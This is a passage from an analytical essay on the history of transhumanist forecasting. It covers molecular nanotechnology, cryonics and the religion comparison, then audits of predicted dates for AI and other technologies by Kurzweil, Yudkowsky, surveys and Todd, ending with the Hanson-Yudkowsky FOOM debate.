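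Smalley's argument about fingers was a poor objection to the proposal in *Nanosystems*, but his question about chemistry was a good one. Researchers have recently formed chosen bonds by mechanical positioning in the laboratory, which supports Drexler's answer for a few reactions but doesn't settle whether one machine could carry out enough different reactions to make most products. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council similarly concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of such systems, and it recommended experiments to find out.

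Drexler lost the political argument more clearly. Early drafts of the law that funded American nanotechnology called for a study of molecular manufacturing. The version that President Bush signed in December 2003 called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly," a process chemists had used for years, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them.

The community survived but changed its original plan. The Foresight Institute helped produce a technical roadmap in 2007, with nearer-term steps toward the final machines. Drexler began to call his proposal "atomically precise manufacturing", since "nanotechnology" now meant something else. The history on Foresight's website ends with a section titled "Moving Toward a World of Human Flourishing", and the institute now also supports work on ageing, the brain and AI safety. A few laboratories still pursue mechanical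 assembly.

People similarly revised the promise of the breeder reactor several times before anyone gave it up. But the nanotechnologists who moved to AI also had a good reason, because AI was progressing faster. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether they were following the evidence or trying to get away from a failure. One way to tell is to check whether they also lowered their estimates for nanotechnology.

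### Cryonics: waiting as part of the plan

In January 1967, members of the Cryonics Society of California froze James Bedford, a 73-year-old retired psychology professor, soon after his death, and he is still in storage. Those decades would be a serious delay for anyone who expected to use a molecular assembler in their own career, but cryonic storage is meant to allow for such a wait. Tissue in liquid nitrogen hardly changes, so revival in 2200 would suit Bedford almost as well as revival in 2050.

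Waiting is still risky, because somebody must keep adding liquid nitrogen. If the storage organisation has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts 100 years is 0.99^100, or 37%, and the chance that it lasts 200 years is 13%. A cryonicist who learns that the repair technology will take a century longer should therefore become less hopeful, even if nothing has happened to the patient.

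One interviewee Jeffrey quotes gives a "100-year window" for the first revival and refuses to narrow it because a narrower answer would be wrong. The interviewee joked that more people would sign up if cryonicists lied and guaranteed revival on 7 July 2084. The lack of a date also keeps investors away. Better research might allow a more exact forecast, but the research needs money, and investors want the forecast first.

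Romain's anthropological study *Extreme Life Extension* (2010) compares cryonics with more common American ways of managing the future. The comparison is apt because many members pay for their storage with life insurance. Romain describes the typical customer as a white, male, atheist, libertarian computer or engineering enthusiast with a comfortable income. In Fight Aging!'s *Investing in Cryonics for the Long, Long Term*, a life-extension advocate quoted that description and took Romain's article as another sign of the divide between students of the soft and hard sciences.

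The membership figures suggest slow growth rather than disillusionment. The Cryonics Society of California had a few hundred members around the time it froze Bedford. Alcor had about 50 members in 1985, about 300 in 1990 and just under 2,000 in 2023, including more than 200 in storage. Its membership grew sixfold in five years, then took more than thirty years to grow sixfold again. The fast growth coincided with the publication of *Engines of Creation*, but also with wider optimism about technology and a well-publicised fight between Alcor and a county coroner. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, reports that the largest increase in cryonics membership later came from Silicon Valley, and warns against studying cryonics apart from the AI, space and anti-ageing projects that grew up beside it.

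Cryonics membership can rise in total while many members leave, and being signed up is weak evidence of a person's confidence. One of Jeffrey's interviewees had a contract and wore a medallion with emergency instructions, but admitted that nobody nearby would know what to do with it. Another, in middle age, had put off signing up to wait for better preservation methods. Waiting may be sensible, since an American of about 45 has only around a 2% chance of dying within five years. A third didn't want cryonics at all, mainly because strangers would decide whether to revive them and into what kind of world, an objection that a better forecast wouldn't remove.

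Farman's *Health beyond the carbon barrier* examines Terasem, a transhumanist organisation whose members treat death as a medical problem but hope to solve it by moving people from biology into computers. Terasem encourages people to save recordings and personal information, from which a future machine might reconstruct them. As with cryonics, members handle delay by doing what is possible now and leaving the difficult part to the future.

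### What people said about late technologies

Most futurists couldn't rest their hopes on cryonic storage, and had to explain to one another and to reporters why the advances they expected had not arrived on time.

In 1998 a journalist wrote that futurists rarely worry about exactly how or when their predictions will come true. Max More complained on the Extropians list that he had told the journalist something quite different. He had refused to say when a major breakthrough in life extension would come, because it depended on other breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict accurately. This was a change from 1995, when Extropians were willing to publish dates.

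Hanson (1998), in *The Problem with Futurism*, replied that the reporter had seen the stereotype so clearly that she missed the exception. He blamed incentives, arguing that people who want attention exaggerate how much the world will change, while academics understate it to show that they can support every claim. Hanson wanted people to bet on forecasts, which was mostly illegal at the time, and to build communities that would discuss any future, however strange, with high standards of argument. More's refusal was honest but left nothing to check. He could have expressed the same uncertainty by giving a 10% chance by one year and 50% by another.

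Some organisations tried to avoid forecasting altogether. In *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, Treder (2009) wrote that the IEET's job was to promote principles that would steer developments in a good direction, not to champion one vision of the future or predict that any amazing technology would definitely arrive. A principle such as fair access to new medicine is useful whichever medicines appear, so it still applies when a technology doesn't arrive on time. But this approach can't escape forecasting, because an institute that discusses the rights of uploaded minds and not the price of insulin has already judged what is likely or important.

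Treder also admitted a mistake openly. He had welcomed a poll as evidence that IEET readers were sceptical of the boldest predictions. When a reader pointed out that he had misunderstood the percentages, he put a correction at the top of the article and thanked the reader by name.

Blaming regulation was especially attractive to libertarians. In December 2011, Fight Aging!'s *Overestimating the Near Future* reviewed medical predictions that the cryonics researcher Mike Darwin and his colleagues had made in 1987. They had expected animal organs to be in fairly common use by the late 1990s, and drugs that partly rejuvenate skin, bone and the immune system to follow early in the 21st century. The blogger said that many of the predicted treatments had worked to some degree in the laboratory, but that regulation had kept them from patients.

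Darwin replied that reviewing his predictions had been "a profoundly depressing experience". In 1999 he and his colleagues had announced that dogs could recover fully after more than 16 minutes without a heartbeat. Twelve years later he still feared dying of a stroke or cardiac arrest because the drugs he had used on the dogs were not available to protect people's brains.

Regulation does slow medicine down and probably explains some of the delay, but not all of it. Drug companies tested NXY-059, a chemical relative of one of Darwin's compounds, but it failed to help stroke patients in a trial of about 3,300 people that ended in 2006. Pig organs took so long partly because human immune systems kept destroying them. Mice offer a fairer test of the complaint about regulation, since researchers can give them experimental anti-ageing drugs without waiting for approval to sell the drugs. If regulation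 were the main obstacle, some mice should already be living far longer than normal. The best-known of these drugs, rapamycin, lengthens their lives by roughly 10 to 25%, which is impressive but far from stopping ageing.

People can also redefine success. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, saying that its mission was "essentially completed", although ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence remained. Its stated goals had been to develop a philosophy, encourage discussion and build a culture of activists, and it had done those things. But few people had joined the Extropians just for the philosophy. An institute can reasonably set goals it can reach, but reaching them is not the same as making progress on the technology.

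Finally, a supporter could look to one technology to deliver another. Cryonicists of the 1960s and 1970s had largely not explained how doctors would revive anyone. In 1984, Alcor's newsletter, *Cryonics*, gave "molecular engineering" as one answer, two years before *Engines of Creation* came out. This made the hope more specific, because people could now ask whether a machine could repair a frozen cell. Some futurists later added another step, superintelligent AI that would invent the nanotechnology. Each step gives believers a reason to keep going, but it also adds something that must work. If AI has an 80% chance of arriving, a 50% chance of then producing repair machines, and those machines have a 30% chance of being able to restore a frozen brain, the chance of revival is 12%, assuming the storage lasts.

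### The comparison with religion

Critics often call transhumanism a religion in disguise, and some transhumanists accept part of the comparison. The leader of a religious transhumanist group told Jeffrey that religion had "deeply informed" the movement's origins. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, wanted science to resurrect the dead. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, expected human minds to join in a worldwide web of thought, and he associated its final state with the return of Christ. Hughes, the co-founder of the IEET, has written that transhumanists share spiritual traditions' desire to escape death and gain superhuman abilities, but seek these through technology.

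Transhumanist stories about the future also resemble religious ones in structure. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world and a weak body, and expect a new world where they will have better bodies. The anthropologist Beth Singler found religious themes on LessWrong too. She studied Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. She compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite.

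This comparison can explain why people keep hoping for immortality after predictions fail, which the study of companies can't. Investors in membranes wanted a return and could put their money elsewhere if the membranes failed, but someone who hopes to avoid death has no such alternative. They still fear death after a predicted date has passed, so they still have a reason to hope. If this is right, expectations about immortality should survive disappointment better than expectations about, say, programming languages. The long life of cryonics is consistent with this. One of Jeffrey's interviewees criticised transhumanists who think their victory is inevitable, and compared them with Marxists awaiting the revolution.

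Wood replies that transhumanism has no scriptures, rituals or prophets and depends on human effort instead of powers beyond human control. The first claim is a little generous, since *Time* called *Engines of Creation* the bible of nanotechnologists. The second is stronger, because believers who can build and test a machine may discover that they were wrong.

Resemblance to religion doesn't show that a claim is false. Alchemists mixed chemistry with mysticism for centuries in the hope of turning other metals into gold. Their methods could not have worked, but the transformation is possible. In 1980, physicists at Berkeley turned a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, at great expense.

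If, as the comparison with religion suggests, people would long for immortality whether or not anyone could achieve it, the number of believers is almost no evidence of whether it is achievable. The same is true of every part of the transhumanist programme, yet some parts have progressed much further than others. In 1990 superintelligent machines and molecular assemblers appealed to many of the same people and had similar religious overtones, so nobody could have used those overtones to predict which would progress further.

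### Those who left

An interviewee who had been on the early mailing lists told Jeffrey that the lists went quiet because students, who had plenty of time to argue about the future, stopped posting once they had a PhD to finish or a company to start. The interviewee said that going back to the Extropians list now was "very sad", but that some of the people who had left it were professors or ran organisations. On this account, most of them left because they were busy and may have kept their beliefs. But the interviewee had stayed in the movement and could hardly know what all the others thought.

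The people who have publicly explained why they left are a small and unusual group. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn read Kurzweil a few years after leaving Bible school and losing her Christian faith. His book strongly influenced her for a time, and she later wrote that its promises were much like the Christian ones she had given up. The philosopher Émile Torres, once a transhumanist, became one of the movement's fiercest critics, mainly on moral and political grounds. Neither seems to have left because a predicted date had passed. The same was true of many people who left Jensen's sect, and of the left-wing transhumanists who quarrelled with libertarians. But someone who quietly concluded in 2005 that nanotechnology wasn't coming had little reason to explain this publicly.

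Others changed their minds without leaving. Yudkowsky still expected superintelligence but reversed his view of whether it would be safe. Darwin still wanted the medicine he had predicted but lost much of his confidence that it would come in time for him.

This evidence doesn't show how common each response was. Even if Jeffrey had chosen the 14 transhumanists at random and seven had reacted to delay in the same way, the true share in the movement could easily have been anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The sample also wasn't random, since its members were prominent enough to find, willing to talk and often friends of one another. Archives have a similar bias, because someone who posts every day for ten years leaves thousands more messages than someone who loses interest after a month.

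The archives could still help correct this. A researcher could draw 200 names at random from everyone who posted to the Extropians list in 1996, trace as many as possible, and ask what they had expected then and what they expect now. Some would misremember, but their old messages would often reveal the errors.

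## Scored forecasts: dates predicted and what happened

A dated forecast shows what someone expected beforehand, so anyone can check it against events, whereas memoirs and interviews show how people explained a delay afterwards. Several people have scored the dates that transhumanists and AI researchers gave. The earlier audits mostly found that forecasters had expected too much too soon, while a recent one found that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. AI's rapid progress explains much of this reversal, but the results also depend on which forecasts people choose to score and how they score them.

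### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used the collection to study when people expected a machine with roughly human abilities. Only 95 of the predictions gave a usable date. Many claims about AI include no date, such as Hanson's 1994 argument that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy.

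Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

Converting each prediction to a single year made the predictions comparable but required some guesswork. A coder could record "within thirty years" as 15 years, reading it as a range, or as 30, reading it as a deadline. A single year also doesn't show how confident the forecaster was.

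The experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven were later than 2100. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people learn to judge well mainly when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone forecasting the first human-level machine gets no such feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular claims about how people choose their dates. One is the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named in 2007. It holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. The two researchers could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the predictions did not fit the law.

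The test checked only whether people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives. A 30-year-old who says "twenty years" has predicted AI within their lifetime, but too early to fit that pattern. The test also didn't cover predictions of immortality, where the temptation to pick a date within one's lifetime should be stronger. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, complained that transhumanists kept setting arbitrary dates for immortality that they could expect to live to see, but nobody seems to have checked that complaint as carefully.

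The other claim, that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, has more support. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 others (39%), and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figures only weak evidence of a preference for this range, which seems right, since two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it.

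Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reported that this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. An AI researcher who used a mathematical model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. When AI Impacts sorted people by occupation, those working on general AI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers.

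This difference could mean that specialists knew more, but AI Impacts pointed to another likely cause: people who expect AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The correction removed the evidence that experts forecast no differently from amateurs, but it didn't show that experts were accurate. Their dates still differed by decades, so most of them had to be wrong.

Another problem is that an audit carried out before the predicted invention exists can identify only the optimists' errors, because no date can yet be shown to be too late. Suppose five people predict AI for 2000, 2010, 2030, 2050 and 2100. An auditor in 2012 will find two failures, both too early. If AI then arrives in 2030, the person who said 2050 will have been as wrong as the one who said 2010, and the person who said 2100 will have been wrong by 70 years, but nobody could have known this in 2012.

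### Dates that have passed

In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when several technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-replicating machines that would consume asteroids. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok graded the answers in 2023. Neither technology exists as of December 2026, so any date up to now was too early, and later dates can't be judged yet.

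The table uses the same scoring for seven other transhumanist forecasts from the period whose dates have passed. Drexler's date is second-hand, from an essay by Yudkowsky.

| Forecaster | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Enough computing power for human-level AI in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Right about the computer, by his own estimate of the brain's power |
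| Drexler, late 1990s | Molecular nanotechnology around 2013 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | War with nanotechnology before 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A self-improving AI that surpasses humans in 2020 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, about 2001 | The same between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Life expectancy rising by more than a year every year within ten years | Wrong |

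Moravec was right about computer speed. He estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second, and Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed for roughly $5 million in 2003. But no human-level AI followed, because nobody knew what program to run on it. In 1997 a member of the Extropians list had cited Moravec's date as a reason to think Yudkowsky's expectation of AI by 2008 was "not so far off", in a message titled *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*. Armstrong and Sotala found this argument often in their collection and rightly object that a forecast based on computer speed works only if its author also shows that AI needs no new ideas.

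Yudkowsky's predicted date for AI also moved from 2008 to 2020 and back to about 2008 within roughly four years. No experiment from that period could justify either shift, so even he probably put little weight on the exact years.

### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Kurzweil is the easiest transhumanist to score because he published long lists of predictions for particular years. He graded himself on 147 predictions for 2009, most of them from a book he published in 1999. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by only a year or two. His admirers often repeat the combined figure, 86%. An engineer who later scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia gave him 7%.

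*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) had volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 so that the result wouldn't depend on one person's opinion. They rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true and about as many as false or weakly false. Armstrong thought this was quite good for forecasts made ten years ahead. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false.

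The 86% and the 7% are for different lists of predictions, which may explain some of the gap. But different scoring rules alone could produce a gap that large. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Good dictation software was on sale by then, but most people still typed. One grader could call the prediction partly right because the technology existed, while another could call it wrong because Kurzweil had said "most".

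In a hypothetical set of 100 predictions, 25 come true by the stated year, 30 come true a year or two late, 31 are true only of prototypes or a few users, and 14 are false. Of the 25 on-time predictions, 19 are things almost anyone would have expected, such as faster computers.

| Scoring rule | Predictions that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late and partial successes count | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| Only complete successes on time count | 25 of 100 | 25% |
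| The same, leaving out the obvious predictions | 6 of 81 | 7% |

These numbers are invented to match the two published scores, but they show that two honest graders could agree on every fact and still report 86% and 7%. The stricter rules aren't always fairer, because a prediction that looks obvious afterwards may have surprised people when it was made, and someone planning a business may not care much whether a product arrives in 2009 or 2011.

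Counting predictions also treats them as independent when they may not be. If a forecaster says that laptops, phones and supercomputers will all get faster, one trend in chip-making will probably make all three statements true or all three false. Correctly forecasting computer speeds for each of a thousand consecutive minutes would hardly be better evidence of skill than correctly forecasting them for one.

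A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. In 2020, carbon nanotube chips were still far from being sold commercially. Live captions and machine translation of ordinary conversation had arrived, though mostly in the previous few years. His best-known software prediction was that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people talking to it by text couldn't tell it from a human. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. That meets the prediction early, although Kurzweil also made a bet on it that requires much longer conversations.

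Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing are his weakest. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by "almost a half a year every year" and would soon grow by more than a year annually. People who lived that long could keep gaining time faster than they used it up. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths, and those gains can't keep accelerating. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date when life expectancy would start growing by more than a year annually from 2011 to 2029.

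The predicted date thus moved 18 years later over a period of 15 years. Someone who began with a very uncertain forecast can reasonably push the date back at this rate, since under Davidson's formula the median date moves two years later with each year that passes without the predicted event. But Kurzweil had claimed to derive his date from a trend, and he was wrong about the trend.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

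In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill humanity. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022), a researcher in AI governance, worried that many readers, especially newcomers, were adopting this estimate because they trusted Yudkowsky. Garfinkel also feared "deference cascades", in which a belief spreads because people trust others who hold it and few check the reasons. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had thought about the subject for a long time.

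Garfinkel's clearest evidence was the forecasts in the table. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and to destroy humanity by default. According to Garfinkel, this was a major reason for founding the Singularity Institute, since a friendly superintelligence seemed the only defence. Yudkowsky then expected the institute's small team to build it. Garfinkel saw a resemblance to 2022, when Yudkowsky again gave an unusually high probability that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

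Garfinkel added some claims about how AI would be built, and argued that Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive. These are harder to score than dated predictions, because people who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about whether an argument for it was weak.

The post angered some readers. One compared it to judging an adult by essays written at school. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the essay on nanotechnology and may have been 17 when he began it. Long before the post, he had told visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person. He had also called his forecast of AI by 2008 or 2010 "only a guess" and warned that it depended heavily on funding. Critics argued that choosing examples this way could make any prominent person who was candid enough to write down their guesses look foolish.

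Garfinkel had called the examples "cherry-picked" in his heading and had mentioned Yudkowsky's age. Garfinkel answered that few teenagers decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then devote their careers to preventing it. This is a good reason to give the nanotechnology forecast some weight. A forecast also stays on a person's record after they disown it, though learning from the mistake should make their later forecasts more believable.

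Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky had explained why he was slow to recognise the danger of AI, but not why he had been wrong about nanotechnology or dates. One of Garfinkel's critics pointed to a 2021 dialogue in which Yudkowsky discussed "a certain teenaged futurist" who had expected AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky wrote there that almost nobody in his circle put probabilities on such forecasts in 1999. He also warned that a forecaster can avoid embarrassment by putting a wide range around the same badly chosen date. He was acknowledging the error, but he came close to presenting it as a virtue, even though a wide range is reasonable when the forecaster really is uncertain.

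The AI forecast may also come to look better than it does now. If a machine that surpasses people in every field arrives in 2030, Yudkowsky's forecast of 2010 will have been 20 years too early. That is a smaller error than a 2001 forecast of 2060, which would have been 30 years too late, even though nothing would have contradicted the later date before 2030. The nanotechnology forecast can't be defended this way, because laboratories in 2026 still have nothing close to an assembler.

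Another commenter said that a mixed record was "the price of entry" for people who do original work, and that Yudkowsky had been early and right in taking AI risk seriously. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities. They can both be right, since the first person to notice a danger deserves a hearing but may have noticed it early partly because they believe in dangers too readily.

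The commenters also disagreed about whether exact probabilities matter. One argued that even if Yudkowsky's confidence were twice what it should be, this would rarely change a grant decision. Another responded with the example of work to prevent pandemics that could kill everyone. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing such a pandemic saves humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. The second commenter had only heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and others put Yudkowsky's real estimate nearer 95%. A 95% chance would still cut the value of the work by a factor of 20, so a donor choosing between causes needs to know how reliable such estimates are.

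Garfinkel later published some corrections. He conceded that his post hadn't done enough to support its main claim, because he had never properly weighed Yudkowsky's errors against his long experience and original contributions. He explained that, while reading old mailing lists and papers, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident prediction guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that he had used the first examples that came to mind. He labelled them cherry-picked because he realised he couldn't show they were typical. He said he would now revise or drop one of the disputed examples, but he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic predictions.

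A handful of selected failures can show that someone is capable of serious overconfidence, which is enough to reject the idea that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good, but not to establish how often he is wrong.

### Researchers who expected too little

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask many people the same question, including people who have never said anything memorable. Grace and her colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. It had barely changed over six years of progress in AI, then moved 13 years closer in a single year, shortly after the release of ChatGPT.

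Nobody can score those dates yet, and they may not represent firm beliefs, because the researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the same survey in 2023, researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so this date should have been close to the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

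Some of the narrower forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. The largest known error concerns mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem. The question's example was the Millennium problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

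Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that forecasters can often estimate how long steady work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea, and gave famous mathematical problems as an example. They seem to have been right that such dates are hard to predict, but the error in this case was in the opposite direction from the ones in their collection.

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own. Some came from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" who regularly answer questions about AI. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and world events. The table gives some of the results.

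| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in skilled-human hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
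| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the first two rows show. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had also underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

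*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, seemed extreme to many readers. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he considered. It even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

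Todd blames his errors on two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also assumed test scores would rise in a straight line. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line puts it at 8% a year later, while doubling every six months puts it at 16%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

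These results are strong evidence that most forecasters underestimated AI's recent technical progress, but they cover a short period and are less varied than the number of rows suggests. The mathematics, programming and software tests measure skills that improved together, so one unexpected acceleration could make every forecast too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Todd's revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

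Many people who follow AI closely expected too little progress, and social pressure may be one reason. A reader commenting on *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought it pushed forecasters towards later, more respectable dates. The reader had once assumed the opposite bias, that forecasters chose early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI. The social pressure explanation is plausible but, as the reader admitted, hard to test. Todd offers an explanation that doesn't depend on social pressure, which is that people who have seen a trend speed up often expect it to slow down again. In many fields they would have been right.

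### Which forecasts get scored

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026 it had graded five and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists unnecessary by 2021. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by the same date. Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. The one success was a forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who read only about AI forecasts in the news could easily conclude that they are nearly always exaggerated.

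The ledger's 20% success rate is compatible with Todd's finding because the two scores measure different things. The ledger records whether bold claims came true by their dates, while Todd looks at whether typical forecasts were too high or too low. Most bold claims can fail even when typical forecasts are too cautious. The ledger's verdicts also don't reflect how late a prediction came true. Altman's agents came soon after his deadline, so he was much closer to the truth than someone who expected them in 2040, whereas radiologists are still at work five years after Hinton's date.

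The table shows what each score covers and how forecasts got into it.

| Score | What it covers | How forecasts were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala | 95 dates for human-level AI, from 1950 to about 2012 | A search of published predictions |
| Kurzweil's 86% | 147 of his own predictions for 2009 | Kurzweil chose and graded them |
| The engineer's 7% | Kurzweil's predictions for many years | A list on Wikipedia |
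| Armstrong's volunteers | Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and later for 2019 | Statements from his 1999 book |
| Garfinkel | A few of Yudkowsky's forecasts and arguments | Garfinkel picked poor ones and said so |
| Surveys by Grace and colleagues | Answers to set questions about AI | Invitations to authors at leading conferences |
| Todd | 18 months of forecasts by several groups | Mostly questions with numerical answers |
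| AI Forecast Ledger | Five settled predictions | The most prominent public claims |

People remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones, which can badly distort a field's reputation. Suppose people make 950 modest forecasts, of which 60% come true, and 50 bold ones, of which 10% come true. In total, 575 of the 1,000 forecasts come true, or about 58%. If reporters remember 40 of the bold forecasts and only 20 of the modest ones, and remember successes and failures equally well, they will recall 16 successes in 60, or 27%. Selection can also help a forecaster who makes hundreds of predictions, because supporters can quote the dozen that came true, as Kurzweil's supporters sometimes do.

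Tables of scored forecasts leave out vague ones. A forecast that AI will "transform society in the coming decades" can't be marked wrong in any given year, while Yudkowsky's forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 was wrong once that year ended without it. Scoring therefore penalizes people who give specific dates, and if a community mocks them for it, fewer people will offer dates to check. It would be fairer to record a refusal to give a date as a missing answer, so that readers could see who avoided the question as well as who answered it badly.

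## Early claims about AI compared with the systems that were built

Before 2012, Yudkowsky, Hanson and others argued at length about how powerful AI would come about and how it would behave. They seldom gave dates, so audits of predicted dates mostly leave these arguments out. By late 2026, the arguments could be compared with AI systems that had been built.

### A sudden jump from a small team

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent weeks on *Overcoming Bias* debating whether AI would "go FOOM". MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", meaning that one AI would leave everything else far behind within weeks or hours. This AI might start as a "brain in a box in a basement", and the Singularity Institute hoped to build it. Hanson also expected thinking machines to transform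 the economy, but through many firms that traded improvements, so no single project would get far ahead.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson put a date on his prediction about the jump, so its absence so far doesn't refute Yudkowsky. But both gave reasons, some of which can be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from 2023, searched about 700 pages of the debate for testable statements and asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by later events.

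Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most clearly about computing power. Yudkowsky thought that good algorithms mattered far more than hardware, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Hanson thought that most successes in AI came from running old methods on cheaper, faster machines. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 used an old kind of design, which its makers could train at a much larger size by using graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months, a total increase of roughly 65,000-fold that readers had no reason to expect from Yudkowsky's view.

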